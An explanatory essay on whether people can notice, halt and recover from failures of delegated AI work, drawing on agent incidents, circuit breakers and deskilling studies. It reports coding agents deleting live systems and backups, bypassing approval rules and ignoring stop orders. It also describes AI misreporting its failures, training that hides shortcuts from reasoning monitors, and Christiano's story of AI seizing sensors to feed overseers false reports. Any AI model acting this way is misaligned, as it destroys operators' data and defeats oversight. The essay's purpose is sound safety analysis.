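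The second incident happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. An engineer assigned Kiro, the company's own coding agent, to fix a bug, and Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated permissions. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which took an AWS service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues write that the inherited permissions let Kiro bypass a rule requiring two people to approve such changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, reports that peer review became mandatory only after the incident. In both accounts, Kiro made the change without a second person approving it.

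Amazon rejected the newspaper's account. It attributed the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected only one of 39 regions and only one service there, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also denied that a second outage mentioned by the newspaper had affected AWS. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that, in this case, an AI agent had.

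Both descriptions of the cause can be true, since the permissions were too broad and Kiro used them badly. But a company chooses its remedy according to the cause it names. If it blames access, it tightens access, and nobody has to ask whether an agent should be deciding to delete live systems. Amazon added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This lets a person refuse a change again, although Wang and colleagues warn that approval steps can become a formality. Amazon did not announce that it was withdrawing Kiro or returning the work to engineers. Gizmodo reports that the company had been pushing its staff to use Kiro instead of rival tools.

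Both responses were fairly successful. The companies noticed quickly, told the public something about the cause and removed one way the same harm could recur. Neither reverted, and it isn't obvious that they should have. The harm was limited, and a coding agent that can't reach live systems without approval is much less dangerous than one that can. But the incidents show that a dramatic failure can pass without anyone seriously reconsidering whether to delegate the work.

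### How a repair can remove the sign and leave the fault

Replit and Amazon changed what their agents could access. Developers can also repair a model by retraining it, but this is riskier because the model may learn to avoid only the malfunctions developers can detect. Carlsmith gave a similar warning about lying.

The insurer's supplier might, for instance, retrain the claims software with a penalty each time a customer appeals against a rejection and wins. The software could learn to judge water damage correctly, but it could also learn to reject claims from customers who rarely appeal, or to write rejection letters that discourage appeals. In any of these cases, fewer rejections would be overturned. A 3% limit on overturned rejections would no longer trigger a halt, and the directors would get no warning if the software was still rejecting valid claims.

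*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning (the working that a model writes out before it answers) as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but this did not mean the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and a monitor that relied on the written reasoning alone would have missed these.

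This was a single training run, so the figures may not carry over to other models. It is still strong evidence that the effect is possible, and it required no intent to deceive. Google must have had a way to detect shortcuts that the model didn't mention. A company with only the written reasoning would have seen the 61% fall and might well have announced that the repair had worked.

Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to Google's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, but uses what they find to harden its systems. If a monitor catches a model exploiting a flaw in a training exercise, Google can fix the flaw without penalising the model's reasoning. The policy is sensible, but it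 may not be enough. Mowshowitz suspects that indirect pressure in training could still be making models' reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

A repair that visibly fails does less damage than one that hides the fault. Wang and colleagues recount how Microsoft's Copilot falsely portrayed a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The false result was removed, but it returned after three days. This was miserable for the journalist, but he and everyone else knew that the problem remained.

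### A story in which people repair every failure they see

Paul Christiano, who imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees, wrote a short story in 2021 about an extreme case of this problem. The people in the story respond quite well to every visible malfunction but still lose control.

It begins with AI systems running factories, warehouses and shipping, managing investments, and helping to design drones and new AI systems. At first people understand what is going on, but as the pace increases, they can no longer tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge the systems by results. They check that their savings grow, that customers like the products, and that their cities survive in war games.

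The first failures then appear. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports excellent quarterly results that don't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything look fine.

People fix all of these problems. They penalise advisers for gains that later turn out to be fraudulent, and they correct audited figures when an audit proves wrong. They stop relying on messages from the city and add satellites and other indicators. The systems learn that a good result today won't count if somebody finds a problem next year. People then also audit the auditors and add so many cameras that anyone who tampered with one would show up on a hundred others.

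Each round of repairs leaves people depending on more machinery that they don't understand. When drones become capable of anonymous kidnapping and extortion, governments keep the attacks in check with regulations and surveillance that make them traceable. Hardly anyone can explain how these measures work, but people can see that nobody is dying. Many are frightened by now. People could still shut everything down, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

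For a while, AI watchdogs explain to people why some development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. But a system trained to find frightening stories will always find some, and eventually people can't tell the real ones from the false ones. Ordinary AI auditors tell them that nothing is wrong, while more sceptical auditors always insist that there is a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Someone who visits a factory and takes it apart finds only components they can't understand.

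At the end, the machinery for detecting problems fails completely, and no report shows the failure. The AI systems seize the sensors and data centres and send themselves good news forever, and people are dead or powerless. People would have prevented an ordinary, visible catastrophe because it would have appeared in the forecasts.

The story is awkward for the optimistic argument because people notice and correct malfunctions throughout, just as optimists expect. Each correction trains the systems to avoid outcomes that people will later report as trouble, and a system can do that by preventing either the trouble or the report. Preventing the trouble is the better strategy as long as people understand the world well enough to catch a false report. The repairs don't guarantee that this will continue once people lose that understanding, and by then no visible failures are left to prompt anyone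 to take back control.

In Christiano's story, getting AI systems to do what people want is somewhat harder than he expected, and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those measures. He expected better mainly because he thought people would probably have longer to work on these problems and would make much more progress, with AI systems helping them. The story runs for about three years from the point where the world becomes noticeably strange, but he guessed that it would really take between three and thirty. He also left out the large effort people would be making to solve the underlying problem.

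However, his story assumes that society handles AI more competently than he expected. With less competent people, he could imagine a messier failure in which AI systems commit fraud and theft everywhere and the means of correcting them collapse much earlier. People would then see plenty of malfunctions, but possibly nobody would be able to deal with them.

The story also depends on people being unable to recognise danger even when someone points it out. In the discussion that followed, a reader asked why some inspecting AI would not earn a reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano answered that if people could be made to understand the danger, they would already be training systems to explain it. So the story requires a plan that does not look clearly bad to people even after they have heard all the objections. He named this as one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic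 than his default view.

### Telling whether a repair fixed the cause

Most delegated work today is much easier to understand than that. An experienced claims handler can read a rejected claim and tell whether the software was right to reject it, so the insurer can test a repair without relying on complaints.

Let's say the directors think it equally likely that retraining cured the software and that it merely taught the software to avoid appeals. Appeals then go quiet. By Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on the odds between two explanations,

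$$\frac{P(\text{cured} \mid \text{quiet})}{P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{quiet})} = \frac{P(\text{quiet} \mid \text{cured})}{P(\text{quiet} \mid \text{hidden})} \times \frac{P(\text{cured})}{P(\text{hidden})}$$

If appeals would go quiet in either case, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. The directors' estimate should stay at 50%, however many quiet months pass.

If the retraining only hid the fault, the software would go on harming customers who never appeal. So the insurer should pick rejected claims at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and have a person reassess them. If a hidden fault makes 5% of rejections wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong rejection ($1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$). If the reassessment finds none, directors who were 50% confident in the repair can be about 96% confident. The audit is good evidence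 only because the retraining did not use it. If the supplier began penalising the software for failed audits, and the software could predict which claims the auditors would pick, a clean audit would become as uninformative as the quiet appeals.

A repair is easier to trust when someone can explain the failure and recreate the conditions that caused it. Replit could order its agent to delete a dummy database set up like a live one and see whether the command goes through. Amazon could give an agent an engineer's permissions and check that a change waits for a second person's approval. Neither test's result depends on what the agent reports or whether it is willing to obey.

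Testing whether an agent will respect a freeze is harder, because a model may behave better if it recognises a test. OpenAI found more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra that the model knew it was being evaluated. When an agent ignores a freeze, removing its access is more dependable than training it to hold back, at least until developers can explain why it disobeyed.

The insurer's audit would also be hard to staff. Whoever reads those 60 claims has to know how an insurer ought to settle them. With its claims handlers gone, the insurer would have to give the job to the few supervisors who have not yet retired.

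## Whether a failing system can be stopped before the harm is done

Noticing a malfunction prevents harm only if someone can stop the system while there is still harm left to prevent. If a failing system does damage at a steady rate $r$, the damage before it stops is roughly

$$H = r \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

where $t_{\text{notice}}$ is as before, $t_{\text{decide}}$ is now the time to decide on a halt, and $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the time for the halt to take effect. Halting is much quicker than restoring human work, which took the insurer months. But software can do a lot of damage in a few minutes, and people are slow by comparison.

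### Three failures that outran the people in charge

On 1 August 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, cost the company more than $460 million. The software, which was not AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of the company's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched that function on. The old function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold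 another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before it did any harm. From about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Almost as soon as trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up. They had no procedure for disconnecting the software, so it kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

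The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If someone had disconnected the software five minutes after the market opened, even without knowing what was wrong, Knight might have lost around $50 million. Disconnecting it would have had a cost, because the software normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and customers would have had to wait or go elsewhere. But that cost was surely much smaller than $10 million a minute. When a system does damage this quickly, it is better to stop it before diagnosing the fault.

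A working automatic limit could have stopped the software almost at once, because the account holding the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit and the position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls of this kind, and Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that it complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

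A person watching the screen could have helped Knight, but probably not PocketOS, a car rental software company. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's database and backups in about nine seconds. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the agent ran into a credentials problem during a routine task in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. When the founder questioned it afterwards, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. That explanation may not be accurate, since agents can give false accounts of their own failures.

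PocketOS at first believed it had lost three months of reservations, but it got its data back. Railway, the company that stored the data, keeps separate off-site backups, and the agent's command had not destroyed those. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact with the founder, although the incident had disrupted PocketOS for about 30 hours. The recovery was partly luck, because Railway had made those backups to guard against hardware failure and fires.

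*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, explains why the deletion was so quick. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface and now also delays the deletion of backups.

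A two-day delay before a command takes effect is a better safeguard than a more alert supervisor. An agent can still issue a disastrous command in nine seconds, but people then have time to notice and cancel it. This works for actions that nobody needs urgently, such as most deletions. An ambulance service can't hold each dispatch for even two minutes in case the computer has made a mistake.

In another case, a person noticed the failure and tried to stop the agent straight away, but it carried on. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but in February 2026 it began deleting her emails anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, and she had to run to the computer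 that hosted the agent. According to Wang and colleagues, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she ended the process there.

Yue's chat messages, like a ban typed into a prompt, worked only if the agent acted on them, but ending the process worked regardless. An emergency stop therefore needs to operate outside the agent and be reachable from wherever people are likely to be when something goes wrong.

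Some effects of a failure continue even after the system is stopped. Wang and colleagues also describe an Australian telecommunications firm whose software agent kept sending technicians to unnecessary jobs while staff tried to stop it. Switching off the agent could not bring back the technicians already on the road.

### Automatic halts in the stock market

With a circuit breaker, nobody has to decide whether to stop in the middle of a crisis, because people have chosen the measurement and the limit in advance. The best-known examples halt trading across the whole US stock market. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors, explains that these halts depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, has fallen since the previous day's close. Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* covers the timing rules.

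| Fall since the previous close | Trigger level if the index closed at 5,000 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | Trading halts for 15 minutes if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 4,350 | Trading halts for 15 minutes if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,000 | The market closes for the rest of the day |

The market normally closes at 4 p.m., so the smaller falls don't halt trading in the last 35 minutes. The exchanges recalculate the trigger levels each day.

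On 9 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% within five minutes of the market opening (Morris, 2020, *Wall Street circuit breakers*). Trading stopped automatically, so nobody had to judge whether the fall was serious enough. Four such halts that month prompted the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) then made the rules permanent at the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange must take part in industry-wide tests of the halts and send the SEC an analysis of each halt that occurs.

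The halts seem to have worked reasonably well. Global Trading reports that a World Federation of Exchanges study found market conditions generally improved significantly after a halt. The study also found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before a halt, contrary to the worry that circuit breakers make traders rush to sell as the limit approaches and so push the market over it. However, the federation represents the exchanges that run the halts, and a before-and-after comparison can't show how much the market would have calmed down without them.

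A circuit breaker also misses anything it does not measure. Knight's software pushed some shares up and others down, so it presumably had little effect on the index. The SEC suggested a more suitable check for Knight, comparing the orders leaving the software with those entering it. With 212 orders coming in and millions going out, even a very high limit would have triggered a halt.

Stock trading is unusually easy to pause. Shareholders still own the same shares after a 15-minute pause, and they can use the time to read the news and reconsider. Most people lose little, though someone who urgently needs cash may suffer. But a patient on a ventilator can't wait 15 minutes for the machine to come back on. A power grid has to match supply to demand continuously, so shutting down its control system without a substitute could cause the blackout operators were trying to prevent.

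How disruptive a pause is also affects where people can set the limit. Suppose a circuit breaker gives ten false alarms for each real failure it catches. A stock exchange might accept ten unnecessary 15-minute pauses. A hospital would be much less willing to lose its drug-dosing software ten times, because nurses would have to calculate every dose by hand during each pause. It would probably set a higher limit to reduce false alarms, but then failing software would do more harm before the circuit breaker stopped it.

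Hospitals and electrical grids can still use automatic halts if the halts are narrow. Grids already disconnect equipment automatically when the supply frequency strays too far from normal, which protects the rest of the network. A hospital could block its dosing software from changing any dose and leave the pumps at the last settings a nurse approved. If the insurer's software exceeds the 3% limit on overturned rejections, it can keep paying the claims it accepts while only the rejections wait for a person to review them.

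### Circuit breakers for AI systems

Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, in which no AI system is trying to resist people but the systems together become too much for people to manage. For example, automated agents might compete for electricity or money so quickly that they exhaust the supply before anyone can intervene. Gruetzemacher compares these circuit breakers with stock-market halts and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors, and argues that introducing them now would be fairly easy politically because other industries already use them.

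The circuit breakers would operate at three scales. Within a company or data centre, they would include automatic kill switches, limits on how fast a system can make decisions, and points where a person must approve the next step. Nationally, regulators could order emergency shutdowns of AI systems across whole sectors, and operators could split networks into separate parts. Internationally, governments would agree in advance how to shut down systems in several countries at once.

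Gruetzemacher adds two rules for the breakers. If a breaker itself fails, the AI systems should disconnect rather than keep running. After any halt, systems should restart in a restricted "safe mode" until people confirm that they have removed the cause. Otherwise, the same failure could start again as soon as the systems reconnected.

Gruetzemacher recommends a different approach for AI systems that deliberately resist control, because they can adapt to whatever people do. People would authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they had verified that it worked. Automatic breakers are also generally unsuitable for shutting down power and other critical infrastructure on a large scale, because a false alarm could be catastrophic. Loss of power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people.

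The measures within companies look the most practical. When harm builds up through many small actions, a limit on how fast an agent can act helps even if nobody has diagnosed the fault or is watching. If Yue's email software had allowed the agent only ten deletions an hour, she would probably have lost ten emails, however many orders the agent ignored. A delay or a required approval helps when a single action can do the harm, as at PocketOS, where the agent did all its damage with one command.

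National circuit breakers would be harder to design because it is unclear what they should measure. Stock exchanges have a public price index, but there is no comparable figure for AI systems across an economy, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection outside the framework. Regulators could still order a halt, but they would have to notice the problem and decide at human speed.

Circuit breakers also do little about gradual dependence. An organisation that delegates slightly more work each month may never see the sudden change that would trip one. It could set a limit on dependence, for instance by requiring people to settle at least a fifth of all claims. But if it crossed that limit, it would need to hire more staff, and halting the software would not provide them.

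Even the rule that systems should disconnect when a breaker fails makes sense only if disconnecting is safer than staying connected. This holds for a trading program, but for hospital software only if staff can manage without it. Gruetzemacher partly addresses this problem by calling for more resilient supplies of food, medicine and power, so that a shutdown would do less harm. Officials would then be more willing to order a necessary shutdown.

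### When to take over and when to hand work back

Many malfunctions are too small to justify a halt, but they may still justify a person taking over for a while. The handover model of Yan and colleagues covers this choice for a single continuing project, such as a piece of software. In one mode, a person directs the work with help from the AI and chooses how much effort to spend checking it. In the other, the AI works autonomously with only a minimal automatic safeguard. Checking adds to the cost of the human mode, and handover fees make it not worthwhile to switch back and forth after every minor error.

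The model includes two kinds of incident, in which the AI either makes a false statement about the project or takes an action that cannot work. In one real coding session, an agent tried to open a file in the wrong location, even though an earlier search had found the right one. About three minutes later, it wrongly reported that a piece of login setup was missing. In the model, either kind of incident can temporarily make both kinds more likely.

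As before, the rate of incidents is a baseline $\mu$ plus whatever remains of the boosts from earlier incidents at times $s_i$. If there is only one kind of incident and the boosts fade exponentially, the formula becomes

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{s_i < t} \alpha e^{-\beta (t - s_i)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the jump after each incident and $\beta$ is how quickly the jump fades.

Suppose the baseline rate is 0.1 incidents an hour, each incident adds 0.5 to the rate, and that increase decays at a rate of 1 an hour. After a long quiet period, the supervisor should expect one incident every ten hours. Just after an incident the rate is 0.6 an hour, and an hour later it has fallen to $0.1 + 0.5e^{-1} \approx 0.28$. If a second incident happens then, the rate jumps to about 0.78. If nothing happens for three hours after the first incident, the rate falls to about 0.12, and the supervisor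 has little reason to stay in charge.

With these numbers, each incident directly causes an average of half an additional incident ($\alpha/\beta = 0.5$). Those incidents cause others in turn, for an average total of $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 1$. Preventing one incident therefore prevents two on average, including the original. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, the boosts fall faster at first than in this example but last longer.

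In those simulations, checking reduces the boosts but not the baseline. If the supervisor checks carefully enough to remove 80% of the boost, the rate just after the first incident is 0.2 an hour instead of 0.6. The same effort during a quiet period would achieve almost nothing, because there would be no boost to remove, so it makes sense to check most carefully just after an incident.

This reasoning depends on errors clustering, as the tests by Yan and colleagues suggested. For the coding agents, they held back 78 sessions with 52 errors for testing. The model with a memory of earlier errors gave the timing and type of each error about 34% more likelihood, on average, than a similar model without one. (This converts the total gain of 15.3 units of log-likelihood into an average per error.) The 90% interval for the total gain ran from 6.1 to 25.2, so the gain was clearly positive, but its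 size was imprecisely estimated.

Only 23 of those 52 errors came after another error in the same session, so they are weak evidence of clustering. One of the five software projects showed a slight loss instead of a gain, and an earlier test on 26 of the same sessions was inconclusive. The second dataset was larger, with 9,017 scored decisions by agents on benchmark tasks, 270 of which contained a failure. The model with a memory predicted those failures better too. Together, the two results make clustering plausible, but the exact numbers aren't reliable enough to set a supervisor's schedule.

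Yan and colleagues then trained a program to manage the handovers in a simulated project. They scored each run on work quality, cost and risk, with higher scores being better. In runs that began with the AI in charge, the program scored −93.6 on average, compared with −98.1 when the AI stayed in charge throughout. In runs that began with a person in charge, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 when the person stayed in charge. A benchmark program that had full information about the simulation did only slightly better, scoring −93.3 and −94.2 respectively.

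They also varied the conditions and trained a new program for each. These are the results for runs that began with the AI in charge.

| Condition | Time under human control | Incidents per run | Runs with three or more incidents close together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46% | 5.4 | 46% |
| Boosts half as large | 1% | 5.6 | 46% |
| Boosts 50% larger | 74% | 5.1 | 39% |
| Human fixed cost 25% lower | 76% | 5.1 | 37% |
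| Human fixed cost 25% higher | 14% | 6.2 | 57% |

Larger boosts led to slightly fewer incidents, because the program gave the human more of the work. When human supervision cost more, the program used much less of it and more incidents occurred. A real company might do the same if human labour became expensive compared with AI, even if its AI had become no more reliable.

Higher handover fees tended to keep work with whoever already had it. When the fee rose from half to twice its standard level, human control rose from 58% to 82% in runs that began with a person in charge, but fell only from 45% to 43% in runs that began with the AI. That small drop gives only weak support to the worry that high fees keep work with the AI once it has been delegated.

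The simulated gains depend on the assumptions that Yan and colleagues built into the model, including that errors cluster and that checking weakens the clustering. The simulations show that flexible handovers can help under those conditions, but not how much they would help a real company. The model also excludes emergencies. The supervisor chooses how urgently to switch, but the switch happens at a random moment, and even at the highest urgency the average wait is a quarter of a unit of time. If each run's eight units stand for an eight-hour day, the average wait is 15 minutes, during which Knight would have lost about $150 million.

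The model's assumption that the supervisor sees incidents promptly would have been false at Knight. If a supervisor there had followed the model's advice but ignored the warning emails, as the rest of the staff did, they would have seen no reason to take over until the losses began.

The assumption that a reliable human can still take over is doubtful when that person rarely does the work. In the runs with the smallest boosts, the person directed the work about 1% of the time, yet in the model they could step in as easily as usual and work as well as someone who had been doing the job all day. People who rarely do a task tend to get worse at it, which makes a handover harder and less effective.

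## Whether people still have the skill to do the work

Anyone who takes over from an automated system has to do work that the system has been doing for months or years. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants, where operators mostly watch automatic controls. Operators who take over need manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting the target. But unused skills fade, so after years of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one.

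The psychologist James Reason, quoted in Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013), pointed out that a control system that rarely fails gives its operators no chance to practise. Staff whose system breaks down every week know its faults and have done the job by hand many times, but if it breaks down once in ten years, the person on duty may have to do the job by hand for the first time when something has already gone wrong. As systems become more reliable, people therefore get fewer warnings and are less able to respond to them.

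In the timing comparison, lost skill lengthens $t_{\text{restore}}$ even if everyone who used to do the work is still on staff. How much this matters depends on how quickly people lose their skills and how quickly they regain them.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They used varying amounts of automation to fly arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (breaking off a landing and climbing away). A co-pilot carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems.

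The pilots' physical skills had held up fairly well. During arrivals, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 10% of cases when flying by hand, compared with 2% with the autopilot. With only 48 altitude assignments in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant. Yet only two of the 16 pilots said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, an instrument that shows pilots how to steer, switched off.

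The pilots were much worse at keeping track of the flight. A flight management computer normally works out where the aircraft is and what should happen next. Without it, they had to navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do but none still practised. Nearly all could operate the equipment, but seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no such error.

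Casner and colleagues also disabled the warnings that normally identify instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The pilots said something was wrong in 47 of the 48 cases, but they often had trouble dealing with it. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, which meant the wings were close to losing lift. Eight pilots set off the warning four or more times.

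So people can notice a malfunction promptly and still be too out of practice to handle it. The results also suggest which delegated work is most at risk. Settling an insurance claim involves remembering procedures and judging unusual cases, which is closer to navigating than to steering. A claims handler would therefore probably lose the important skills first.

Pilots made more navigation errors the more often their thoughts wandered from the flight (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think that pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, which would be a simple remedy. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because the study had only 16 pilots and weaker pilots may find it harder to concentrate. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so it's unclear how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues also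 describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots and tested them before and after four months without flying. The pilots' physical skills had mostly lasted, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence on AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

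The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that other differences between the patients also affected the result.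 She adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do much of their looking.

The results with AI switched on are also hard to explain by deskilling alone. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those procedures, compared with 28.4% before they had AI, although this difference could be chance. Their skills may have declined too much for the AI to make up for it, but a change in patients or workload seems at least as likely. Detection without AI also fell unevenly. The rate for the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be chance.

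Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason, because the doctors performed almost as many unaided colonoscopies after the AI arrived as before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, suggest instead that doctors with a reliable AI may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on other parts of the examination. Either way, the doctors would have changed a habit, which they could presumably reverse faster than they could relearn a lost skill. In their reply to the letter, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

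A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 is the closest thing to a replication. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

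| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range allows for a modest loss but not the 31% drop in odds that Budzyń and colleagues estimated, though the comparison is rough because the two studies measured different outcomes. The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because these doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

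Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. If so, the effect may wear off once people stop using AI, which would make it easier to go back to working without it.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in their unaided work, and the others showed no significant change. This is some evidence that using AI does not erode doctors' skills, though three years of experience could have offset a loss. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points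 out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, perhaps because the AI drew their attention to trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so the AI may not have caused the difference. Still, the overall detection rate could stay steady while detection of the most important growths declines.

The evidence that AI causes lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. But the colonoscopy doctors delegated little to the AI. They still steered the camera, examined the bowel and decided what to remove, while the AI only pointed out possible polyps. An insurer's staff who stop reading claims altogether delegate far more of their work.

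### A model of how skill fades and returns

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict what heavier delegation would do. They let $H$ stand for human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full skill, and $D$ for the share of the work that people delegate. Skill then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = a(H + e)(1 - H)(1 - D) - bHD$$

The first term is learning, which comes only from the share of the work people still do, $1 - D$. People learn faster if they already have some skill, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small constant $e$ allows a complete beginner to start learning. The second term is forgetting, which is faster the more people delegate.

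If people delegate everything, the learning term disappears and skill decays exponentially. Park and colleagues chose a decay rate of $b = 0.02$ a week to match the Polish study. At that rate, skill falls by $1 - e^{-0.24} \approx 21\%$ after 12 weeks and by $1 - e^{-1.04} \approx 65\%$ after a year.

A second equation describes how much people choose to delegate:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1 - D)\left[\gamma(K - H) + \delta \bar{D}\right]$$

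$K$ is the AI's capability on the same scale as $H$, and $\bar{D}$ is how much everyone else delegates. The constants $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set how strongly people respond to each. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and their skill then falls, which makes the AI look even better by comparison. In simulations with 100 people, a small improvement in the AI made human skill collapse. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while $K$ was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at $K = 0.85$ and 0.16 at $K = 0.90$.

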